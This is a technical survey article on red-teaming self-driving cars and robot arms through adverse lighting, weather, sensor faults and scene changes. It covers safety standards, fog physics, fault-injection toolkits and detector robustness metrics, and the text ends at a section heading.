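# Red-teaming vision systems and autonomous agents: sensor conditions, the edge of the training distribution, and failures between components

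## What does it mean to red-team a system that sees and acts?

Red-teaming a system means trying to make it fail before it goes into use, to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from military and computer-security exercises in which one team plays the opponent. Testers red-team a chatbot by writing prompts, but they red-team a self-driving car or a robot arm by changing its physical conditions, for example by testing under a low sun, smearing the lens, or placing a bottle in the arm's path. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) locates the risk of such systems in the physical scene rather than in the user's intent.

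These systems run in a loop. Sensors collect data, software turns the data into a movement, and the movement changes what the sensors detect next. The loop can fail because light, weather or faulty hardware spoils the data, because the training data hardly covered the situation, or because components that each pass their own tests fail in combination.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

The classic automated driving system is a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next. Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues (2020) describe the usual order in *A Survey of Autonomous Driving*. When a car approaches a parked van at dusk with a pedestrian beside it, the camera collects light for a few thousandths of a second and outputs a grid of pixel values. Perception software turns the grid into a list of objects with positions and sizes, while a localization module works out where the car is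 on its map. A prediction module forecasts what the objects may do over the next few seconds, such as the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The planner chooses a path and speed that leave room for that, and the next frames have already arrived by the time the control module converts the path into steering and brake commands.

In a strict version of this design, the planner never receives the pixels. If the pedestrian is missing from the object list, the planner correctly computes a path for an empty road. Yurtsever and colleagues count this spread of errors from one module to the next among the main weaknesses of modular systems. Their example is a fatal Tesla crash in which the perception module classified a white trailer as sky. An object can also be lost after it has been detected. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that ran into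 the back of an articulated bus. The system had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear.

Modularity does help the tester. Engineers can inspect what any component passes to the next, and they can add a hard emergency rule on top of the planner without changing the planner.

An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn images into steering and pedal commands, with no interfaces between components to inspect. The network is often trained on recordings of human drivers. Yurtsever and colleagues consider the system's biggest shortcomings to be that it lacks hard-coded safety measures and is hard to interpret. The robot counterpart is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") directly into arm movements. If the arm knocks over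 a glass, testers have no object list to check, so they can't tell from the outside whether the network failed to detect the glass or detected it and moved the arm anyway.

### Searching, estimating and scoring

Red-teaming, validation and benchmarking all involve running the system and counting failures, so they are easy to confuse. Red-teaming tests whether a failure exists and shows what it looks like. Validation estimates how often failures will occur in use. Benchmarking runs every system on the same fixed set of tasks and gives each a score for comparison.

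Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a notation that makes the difference exact. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, for instance the glare at each moment and the moves of the other cars. A simulator f turns x into a course of events f(x), and ψ stands for the courses of events that satisfy the safety requirement. The tester can then set out to do any of these:

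- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x with f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(x), where p describes how probable each sequence of disturbances is in the real environment.
- Failure probability estimation: compute P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], the expected share of failures when the disturbances follow p.

Corso and colleagues call all of this "safety validation". In the narrow sense, validation means estimating the probability of failure, P(fail), and red-teaming is falsification, sometimes aimed at finding the most likely failure.

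Falsification does not need p, so it can find rare failures quickly but cannot estimate how likely they are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that low sun, fog and a white lorry coincide on one trip in 100,000, and that the car then always crashes. A thousand randomly chosen trips would have about a 1% chance of including this failure. A search that steers towards bad visibility might find it in twenty tries. The random trips would very probably include no such crash even though the search had found one, and both results would be correct.

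Estimating the failure probability also produces a distribution of failures, so one procedure can serve all three purposes, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) sets out. Falsification methods are less useful for estimating the probability because, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), they tend to converge on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

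A model that does well on a benchmark can still fail often under red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues added one object to each scene in LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, without changing the instructions. Their program recorded the arm's path in the original scene and placed the object where the gripper would pass, close or move back and forth. It then ran the model and moved the object closer to the path until the arm committed the targeted violation, for at most ten rounds. The original task had to stay feasible. Across six VLAs, the average violation rate ranged from 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. π0.5, one of the more capable models, had the highest rate, while OpenVLA, the weakest of the six at the ordinary tasks, had the lowest. One version of OpenVLA succeeds at only 53.7% of LIBERO's long tasks even without an added object. Zhang and colleagues think this weakness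 probably explains OpenVLA's lower rate for hazards that need two events in order, presumably because an arm that gets stuck early never reaches the second event.

So a lower figure here does not mean a safer robot. The 95.5% is the share of runs that failed in scenes a program had tuned to produce failures, not the chance that a robot in somebody's kitchen does harm. The experiment does show that one misplaced object can cause failures in models that do well on the benchmark. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar idea to the shape of the objects. Small deformations caused catastrophic failures in grasping, insertion and drawer-opening that standard evaluations had not exposed.

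Regulators' lists of test scenarios resemble benchmarks. In DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), the French transport administration distinguishes two kinds of scenario. Assessors weight the first kind by frequency and severity. The second kind is hand-picked, and the vehicle faces these scenarios however rare they are. The report compares this second kind to a driving-licence exam. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems contains such a list, which includes rain, snow, fog and light intensity.

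### Where the system should work, and what counts as failing

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the maker specified the system for. These might be motorways in daylight without snow for a car, or closed cartons under ten kilograms in an evenly lit hall for a robot arm. ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, also includes the vehicle's state, such as its speed and its sensors' capabilities.

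A human driver can decide when fog is too thick to drive in, but Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to make that decision itself. It must refuse to start a trip outside its operational design domain (ODD), and it must respond acceptably when a sudden change takes it outside the ODD mid-trip. A tester therefore has reason to examine its behavior both inside and outside the ODD.

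The training distribution is the range of situations in the data a model learned from, and how often each occurred. A driving model may have learned almost entirely from dry days in two cities, and a robot model from demonstrations in which the mug always stood upright with its handle to the right. The ODD is the maker's statement and need not match the training distribution. For example, a maker can include light snow in the ODD based on a few hours of snowy footage. Conditions that the ODD includes but the training data barely covers are an obvious place for a red team to start.

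Every test also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. For a car, the simplest rule is that it must not hit a pedestrian. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which is less ambiguous than plain language. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: □(¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)). It means that at all times (□), it must not be the case (¬) that two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and (∧) less than 100 feet vertically.

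For robot arms, Zhang and colleagues build their oracle from yes/no conditions checked at each moment of a run. Some violations, such as a collision, can be detected from a single moment. Others require an event to repeat more than a set number of times, such as knocks against the same object, or two events to happen in a given order. They score task success separately, and some runs are both successful and unsafe. A benchmark that checks only task success, such as whether a bowl reached a plate, would pass those runs.

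Collisions are easy to judge, but it is harder to judge a car that brakes half a second late in mild glare and hits nothing, because nobody has written down the correct braking moment for every scene. Testers call this the oracle problem. Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, get around it with a metamorphic test, which compares related runs when no correct answer is available. They run the same traffic scene twice, once with clean perception and once with degraded perception, and flag the scene if behaviour gets worse by more than a set margin. They call the result an indicator of inconsistency, not a complete oracle. Their simple simulator has no camera images, so "glare" means errors in the positions and speeds that the driving policy receives.

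The last distinction is between open-loop tests, where the system's output doesn't change its next input, and closed-loop tests, where it does. In an open-loop test, the tester plays back a recorded drive and compares the planned path with the one the human driver took, or compares a robot model's predicted gripper movements with those in a recorded demonstration. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car that underestimates its speed gets too close to the car in front and has to continue from that position, and a robot arm that nudges a bottle has to work around the bottle's new position.

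Open-loop tests need few resources and can use real footage, but they cannot show whether small errors build up or the system recovers from them. Closed-loop tests can show both, but they require a simulator, a test track or a real robot. They also make the search for failures much larger. Corso and colleagues note that when the system and its environment affect each other at every step, a failure is a whole trajectory, and the number of possible trajectories grows combinatorially.

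### A broken part and a part that is not good enough

A system that depends on cameras and machine learning can be unsafe even when it does exactly what its designers intended. A camera that meets every specification on its data sheet can still fail to separate a pedestrian in dark clothes from the glare of a low sun. ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for car makers, deals with malfunctions such as a short circuit, a software bug, or an image sensor that stops delivering frames. It was written on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it works as intended.

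ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. (ISO has since marked the edition for revision.) It addresses two kinds of weakness, which it calls functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, for example when a car cannot process an uncommon road sign because nobody listed it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the available computing power. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) adds that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the insufficiencies of AI components, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

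An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scene, sets off the hazardous reaction. In these terms, red-teaming means searching for triggering conditions. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The classifier's low accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made that sign look like a car on that stretch of road is the triggering condition. Harm also requires a further circumstance, such as a following driver who cannot stop in time.

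ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. A successful red-team run moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and a repair that works moves it on to Area 1. The scenario of a white trailer against a bright sky moved from Area 3 to Area 2 through a fatal crash. Nobody can observe the size of Area 3 directly, and people disagree about how much evidence is enough to call it small. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard rests on the assumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. The list of robotaxi incidents in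 their paper gives reason to doubt that assumption.

The border between the two standards is less clear on a real vehicle. ISO mentions ice blocking a sensor as a condition that requires a response from the driver or the system, and it lists windscreen optics and a vibrating sensor mount as things to examine. A cracked lens or a dead row of pixels is a hardware fault, but it also degrades the image that the perception network receives, so it makes sense to test faults and bad weather together.

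### Accident and attack

Attackers can make these systems fail deliberately. A sticker can prevent a classifier from reading a stop sign, and a laser can make a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses) detect points from objects that do not exist. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in town, where the function then misses a stop sign.

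In practice, accidents and attacks differ in how the disturbance x arises. Weather conditions occur with some probability p(x), so when testing for accidents, the tester has to ask how often a condition occurs. An attacker picks the worst x available regardless of p(x) and can use it repeatedly, so the tester has to ask how much effort the attack takes.

If the shadow of a bridge and a dark band from a projector put the same pixels on the sensor, the same network makes the same error, whether or not anyone intended it. Test methods can also blur the distinction between accidents and attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks on VLAs that used a search to find disruptive lighting, but a lamp or a window could produce some of that lighting by accident. Their own method places an ordinary object, as a careless person might, but uses an optimiser to choose the spot. A failure found this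 way belongs among the accidents if a real lamp, window or untidy table comes close to reproducing it, and is a security problem if it appears only with a projector and a carefully computed pattern.

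## How do testers reproduce bad light, bad weather and broken sensors?

Automated cars usually combine cameras with radar, and often with lidar, while most robot arms rely on cameras alone. Fog that hides a parked car from a camera barely weakens a radar echo, so a tester simulating fog has to know how it affects each sensor.

### What light, weather and dirt do to each sensor

In the dark, a camera has to collect more light, and every way of doing so has a drawback. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists the options: a higher ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity) can add noise, a longer shutter time blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. Most cameras can choose these settings themselves, which is called automatic exposure.

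Glare from a low sun can push some pixels to their maximum value, so that a pedestrian in that part of the frame leaves no trace. Software cannot recover the pedestrian from that frame, because it has only the sensor's signal to work with. Fog lowers contrast, and snow covers lane markings and can reflect enough light to dazzle the camera. In rain, drops on the windscreen distort the view. The wipers also briefly block the camera, according to an American Automobile Association (AAA) engineer quoted in *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022).

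A lidar works with its own light pulses, so darkness does not affect it. Fog affects it badly, because the light has to cross the fog twice and the droplets send back echoes of their own. In dense fog, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports a doughnut-shaped ring of false points around the sensor. Rain and snow also add false points nearby and remove real ones far away, according to *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), which presents a method for simulating weather in lidar data. Fog removes all points beyond a certain distance and makes the remaining distance measurements less accurate. Puddles also remove points, because they deflect the beams.

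Radar does best in fog because its waves are much longer than fog droplets and pass almost undisturbed. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, give a wavelength of about 4 millimetres for a 77 GHz car radar, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Lidar light has a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre, close enough to the droplet size to scatter strongly.

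Raindrops are much bigger, and published estimates differ on whether they weaken radar or lidar more. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calculates that rain weakens radar more than lidar, though neither by much. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives the opposite order for heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, with losses of about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar and 35 for lidar. At those rates, over the 200-metre round trip to an object 100 metres away, radar would keep about 63% of its echo and lidar about 20%. A tester who simulates rain has to pick one of these models, and the choice partly determines which sensor appears more reliable.

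Radar has other weaknesses, including low resolution. Its waves can also bounce off walls and barriers on the way back, which produces "ghost" objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, also lists water and dirt on the radar's cover, which weaken the signal. Dirt on a camera leaves semi-opaque patches in the image, and dirt on a lidar leaves a blind patch in the scan.

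Snow can build up on sensors quickly. Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* shows recordings from a vehicle in wet, sticky snow. Within 8.5 seconds, the lidar scan and the camera image had visibly deteriorated, while the radar deteriorated more gradually.

### Editing the pixels

The easiest way to imitate a bad condition is to edit a good image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this into a standard test, ImageNet-C. They took labelled photographs from ImageNet and applied corruptions such as noise, blur, fog, frost, snow, changed contrast and JPEG compression, each at several levels of severity. They wanted to measure how accurately classifiers label images with ordinary damage, so they did not search for the worst possible edit as an attacker would.

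When a tester adds artificial fog to a photograph of a dog, the label "dog" still holds, and the tester can raise the severity until the classifier fails. But the severity has no physical unit, so "fog, severity 3" does not correspond to any visibility in metres. These edits also don't account for distance, because a flat image doesn't record it, whereas real fog hides a distant lorry far more than a nearby kerb.

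Do the results predict anything about real weather? Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They took many models trained on the same clear-weather street scenes. They scored each on images with fifteen synthetic corruptions, and again on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Then they calculated how closely the two sets of scores moved together, where 1 would be a perfect match:

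| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average is good enough to help choose between models, but single corruptions are less dependable. Synthetic snow predicts the ranking of models well even though it looks unlike real snow to a person, while synthetic frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. The name of a corruption is therefore a weak guide to the weather it represents. The poor result for night is expected because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. A high correlation means only that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other, and a model may still lose a different amount of performance on each.

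### Calculating the fog

Physics-based methods use distance. For a camera, the usual starting point is Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness I of each pixel in fog:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to the object. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β measures how dense the fog is.

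A tester can calculate β from the visibility V in a weather report. One convention defines V as the distance at which contrast falls to 2% of its clear-air value, so exp(−βV) = 0.02 and β = 3.912/V. If visibility is 50 metres, β = 3.912/50 = 0.078 per metre. The sensor then receives exp(−0.78), or about 46%, of an object's own light from 10 metres away, and under 10% from 30 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 20, the wall right behind it 100, and the fog 200 (these values are invented). In clear air, the coat and the wall differ by 80 levels. At 10 metres in this fog, their brightnesses are about 118 and 154, a difference of about 37. At 30 metres they are about 183 and 190, and a detector has to find the pedestrian from a difference of about 8 levels.

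Two test reports can both give a visibility of 50 metres but describe noticeably different fog if they use different thresholds to define visibility. Panwar and colleagues use a 5% threshold. At 50 metres' visibility, this gives β = 0.060, which means about 17% of the light from an object 30 metres away reaches the camera.

Lidar light travels to the object and back, so the share that survives the fog is exp(−2βd). With β = 0.078, that is about 21% for an object at 10 metres and just under 1% at 30 metres, before counting the ordinary weakening with distance. The simulator that Panwar and colleagues use also calculates the echo from the fog. If that echo is stronger than the object's, the simulator replaces the real point with a false one closer to the sensor.

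Panwar and colleagues applied both models to 666 scenes from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each scene exists in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and the cars are in the same places each time. Testers can't make this comparison in real fog, because the traffic and light also change and they can't control the fog's density.

Testers can also start with real sensor data and add simulated weather to it. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, add calculated fog to real lidar scans from clear days. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) does the same for snow. Its program scatters virtual snow particles around each laser line, works out which beams hit them, and changes the measured points accordingly. It also simulates wet ground. In both cases,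 detectors trained on the simulated weather did better on real foggy or snowy scans. This is decent evidence that the simulations get something right, but a simulation can be good enough for training and still be wrong about how often a detector fails.

The equation assumes fog of one density and one brightness A, but at night the light in the fog comes from headlamps and street lamps and varies across the image. It also leaves out drops on the lens and wet roads.

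Off-the-shelf simulators can mislead testers about how well sensors work in bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) points out that bad weather in CARLA mainly changes the camera image, while lidar and radar keep working as if the air were clear. A tester who only switches on the fog will therefore overrate lidar as a backup for the camera. The 2026 paper uses LISA to add weather effects to the lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, citing the lack of a known validated model of how weather degrades radar. Panwar and colleagues also leave the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that fog hardly affects it. Such tests can't show how well radar withstands bad weather, because the testers assumed it would be unaffected. That assumption is reasonable for fog, but doubtful for heavy rain and wrong for a radar covered in slush.

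### Breaking the sensor on purpose

Sensors also fail when a cable comes loose, a mount shifts after a bump, or a driver program crashes. Waiting for these faults to happen on a test drive would take far too long, so testers inject them into the data by altering a recording or live data stream from a working sensor to look as if the sensor had failed.

Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 such routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). It covers hardware, weather, calibration and software problems, and some combinations, such as a cracked lens with condensation in the crack. Most routines have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. A fault can last for several consecutive frames. The program records which frames it damaged and how, so another tester can recreate the same failure.

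The details of a fault affect how easy it is to notice. In the toolkit, a camera whose driver software has crashed keeps delivering the last good frame, so a car in the picture never gets any closer. This is harder to notice than a black image because the picture looks perfect. A crashed lidar delivers an empty scan instead.

A delay is similar, in that every frame is sharp but old. The toolkit delays camera and lidar data by up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds. At 50 km/h a car travels 11 metres in that time. To simulate miscalibration, the toolkit rotates or shifts the lidar's points relative to the vehicle. At a distance of 50 metres, a rotation of one degree shifts an object's apparent position by almost 90 centimetres, enough to make a cyclist in the lane appear at its edge or outside it.

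Testers can also inject faults into a running system. *FaultGene* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the car's real computer drives through a simulated world. The set-up delays the sensor data and counts a frame as lost if it arrives later than the perception model can tolerate. It also alters the recorded position and angle of the sensors, and flips single bits in the processors. The loop is closed, so the tester can see whether a short dropout leads to a crash or only a late correction.

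*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) runs the driving system with and without a fault and compares the results to decide whether the fault caused a failure. Its sixteen camera faults include dust on the lens, overexposure, and a camera knocked out of position by a bumpy road.

Injection reproduces dropouts and delays almost exactly, because a missing frame has the same effect whatever caused it. It is much less exact for gradual damage. Possenti and colleagues base some severity levels on physics. For example, a radar antenna that loses half its elements loses about 6 decibels of gain. Most levels are rules of thumb, and the team has not calibrated any of them against measurements of damaged sensors. They therefore call the results "sensitivity evidence". If a detector survives "moderate" dirt and fails at "severe", the tester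 knows that dirt is a problem, but not how long a car can go unwashed before the detector fails. The results for combined faults need even more caution, because the team created the combinations by pairing single faults rather than from failures seen on the road.

### Asking an image model for rain

Generative image editing can change the weather in a photograph without simulating the physics. The tester gives an image model a photograph of a clear day and an instruction such as "add heavy rain with wet road surfaces". The model has learned from huge numbers of pictures what rain looks like, including the reflections on asphalt and the glow around headlamps that simple pixel edits leave out.

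*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four generative models with two conventional pixel-editing libraries. All six methods had to add fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 photographs. Three AI models that can interpret images judged the results. An edit passed if it showed the condition convincingly and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

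The best generative model, Qwen, passed in 94.8% of judgments, compared with 26.3% for the best conventional library. The gap was smallest for fog, where the libraries reached 62% and 64%, but one of them reached only 3% for snow.

The two approaches fail differently, which matters more to a tester than the overall score. When the better conventional library failed, the image almost always looked artificial, whereas in two-thirds of Qwen's failures the only fault noted was a change to the scene. If Qwen removes a distant cyclist while adding rain, the image is still labeled "cyclist", so the test counts a miss even though the detector was right to find none. A person or program therefore has to check every edited image against its original.

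The scores are shaky. Ruck and colleagues, at the company Advai, did not have people check the judgments. One judge accepted only 44% of the edited images, while the other two accepted 72% and 76%. Real photographs of snow passed 91.7% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen's snow images. The team suggests that the generative models may exaggerate the weather, making it easier to recognise. They trust the ranking of the methods more than the percentages, which seems right.

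Prompting an image editor for "heavy fog" also doesn't set β, the fog's attenuation coefficient, or a visibility in metres, so the tester can find out that a detector fails but not at what fog density it begins to fail. The edit changes only the camera image, so the lidar scan from the same drive still shows clear weather.

Video is harder, because the rain has to stay consistent from frame to frame. Pairs of videos showing the same drive in good and bad weather would make it easy to train a model, but they don't exist. *RealWeather* (2026) generates clear-weather versions of real bad-weather videos and learns from the resulting pairs. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) combines a generative model with conventional computer graphics, which keep the shapes in the scene fixed. It still has trouble with splash from other vehicles and with fog heavy enough to hide the background.

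### Making real weather

Testers can reproduce bad weather with real water in a weather hall. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, put four lidar systems into a fog chamber and recorded how each was disturbed. They attribute much of the trouble to eye-safety rules, because lidars already work near the permitted limit and manufacturers cannot simply increase the laser's power. ROADVIEW (2026), a four-year European research project on driving in bad weather, used a much larger facility at Roding in Germany. Its hall can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour, fog with a visibility of about seven metres, and night-time lighting.

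A hall lets the tester control the conditions while keeping the physics real. All the sensors are exposed to the same fog, including the radar, for which modellers lack a validated formula, and the tester can repeat the run. The drawbacks are cost and limited variety, since a hall holds only a short stretch of road and a few targets, not a junction full of traffic. Testers also need to check artificial rain. At the outdoor rain facility that Aksoy describes, the team measured the sprinklers' output with buckets and a disdrometer, which records the size and speed of drops.

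Simpler rigs can test a whole car. The AAA mounted a high-pressure water jet on the roof, aimed it at the windscreen in front of the camera, and drove towards a stationary dummy vehicle on a closed course. According to Grant, the cars hit the target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h. The jet reproduces water on the glass very well, and the test is closed-loop, since the car has to brake. But no rain falls between the car and the target, so the result is weak evidence about how a car that relies on lidar would perform in rain.

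Testers who work outdoors have to wait for natural weather. TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (2025) describes a campaign in Scotland where the sensors and targets stand still. Before and after each snowfall, the team records a reference signal in dry air with visibility over two kilometres. They measure the snow itself with a disdrometer. Because the sensors and targets don't move, any change in the signal probably comes from the weather. But a stationary setup cannot reproduce the slush that builds up on a moving car, or the road spray that *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) studies.

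Driving through real snow includes all of that, but the tester can't control the conditions and usually gets less coverage. ROADVIEW's Snowy Scenes dataset contains more than 22,000 samples, all recorded in real snow in Finland, but they come from only 14.4 kilometres of driving.

### When the room gets darker but the image does not

A tester can change the light in a room by switching off a lamp, which seems easier than reproducing weather, but the image the software receives also depends on the camera.

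Baek and colleagues built a dataset by displaying 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographing the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off, under many combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture. This produced 202,000 images whose noise, blur and lost detail came from a real camera. A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps matter less than they would for a solid object. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a later version of the dataset uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting. Automatic exposure is designed for people, but Baek and colleagues found that the images people find attractive are not necessarily the ones a model classifies best.

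*Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) shows how much automatic exposure can distort a robot test. Cowling tested four policies, programs that turn camera images into arm movements: ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5. He trained all four on the same 50 demonstrations. A small, low-cost arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, while ignoring two red balls. One camera viewed the scene from the front and another was mounted on the wrist.

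Each of the four policies made ten attempts in normal light (about 520 lux) and ten in low light (about 45 lux), with the ball in the same ten starting positions. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. No policy's number of successes differed by more than one between the two conditions.

The policies had hardly been tested on dark images, so this result is weak evidence that robot policies are robust to darkness. Cowling measured the recorded video and found that average brightness had fallen by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. When he read out the camera settings afterwards, both cameras were on automatic exposure, which had most likely made up for the missing light.

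The normal-light condition matched the brightness in lux of the light in which Cowling had recorded the demonstrations, yet the front camera's images were warmer in tone and 47% more saturated than the training images. The low-light images were closer to the training images in colour, despite a large difference in lux. Lux readings alone therefore don't reliably show how closely test images match the training images.

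Cowling recommends that testers log the camera settings along with the lux value and compare the images with the training data. To learn whether the policy itself can cope with darkness, testers should lock the exposure at the setting used in training. The camera's automatic correction also complicates comparisons with simulation, where a lighting change usually alters the image directly.

The experiment is so small that its success rates support only a weak conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. With ten attempts per condition, even a fall from 70% to 40% for one policy would probably go undetected. Cowling accidentally ran Diffusion Policy in low light twice, which showed how noisy a block of ten attempts is. The policy succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched for only six of the ten ball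 positions, about as many as expected by chance.

He tested normal and low light on different days. The low light came from screened daylight instead of lamps, so its colour and direction changed along with its brightness. He scored every attempt himself, knowing which condition it was. He is the founder of a robotics firm, fysical.ai, but he declares no competing interests and has published the data and code.

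The most important gap is that he never ran the test with the exposure locked. The brightness measurements are solid, but the explanation for them is an inference from the settings. Repeating the 80 attempts with the exposure locked on both cameras would test that explanation and show for the first time how these four policies handle a dark image.

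## How much do vision systems lose in these conditions?

Researchers have mostly measured these losses in object detectors, the programs that mark cars, pedestrians and signs in camera images or lidar scans. Far fewer have measured how much worse a whole car brakes. The apparent size of a loss also depends on which score researchers use.

### Scoring a loss

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector attaches a confidence to every object it reports. For one class, such as pedestrians, the tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step and records precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector found) at each step. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

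To score robustness, testers divide the mAP on corrupted data by the mAP on clean data. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, average this ratio over N corruptions and call the result the mean resilience rate:

mRR = (1/N) · Σ (mAP_i / mAP_clean)

One system they tested is BEVFusion, a well-known network that merges camera images and lidar scans into a single map seen from above. On clean recordings from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, it scored 68.5. With heavy simulated fog on both sensors it scored 58.9, with snow 56.4, and with motion blur 50.8. The ratios are 0.860, 0.823 and 0.742, so BEVFusion kept about 81% of its clean score on average. (The paper prints 81.5%, slightly more than its own mAP values give.)

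A detector can keep a larger share of its score than another and still perform worse. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) simulated dirt on the lenses of a camera-only version, and its mAP fell from 35.6 to 20.9. When they deleted 90% of the points from a lidar-only version, its mAP fell from 64.7 to 34.1. The camera version kept 59% of its score and the lidar version 53%, but the damaged lidar version still scored much higher.

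Both scores use fixed severities, so they don't show where a detector starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure that point directly. They take an ordinary photograph x and apply a filter φ, such as artificial fog, at a strength i that rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector M gives a different result from the one it gave on the untouched photograph:

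FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

"Differs" means the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the old one closely enough. The average over all the photographs is called the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and higher is better.

Suppose one detector first fails at fog strengths of 20%, 60% and 100% on three photographs, and another at 55%, 60% and 65%. Both have an AFFC of 60%, but in light fog (30%) the first detector has already lost an object, while the second has lost none.

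Pettersen and Zhu nevertheless treat the average as a limit. Faster R-CNN, one of their detectors, has an AFFC of 70% in fog, and they call this a "fog intensity limit" that provides actionable safety information. An average is too high for a safety limit. If the failures lie roughly evenly around it, the detector has already failed on about half the photographs by the time the fog reaches 70%. The standard deviation also exceeds 30 percentage points for some combinations of model and condition. Pettersen and Zhu suggest combining the average with the standard deviation, but a low percentile would be safer still.

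The coefficient also measures how much a detector's output changes, not whether it is correct. A detector that mistakes a van for a bus in the clean photograph and makes the same mistake in fog gets a perfect score.

### Which detectors fail first, and in what

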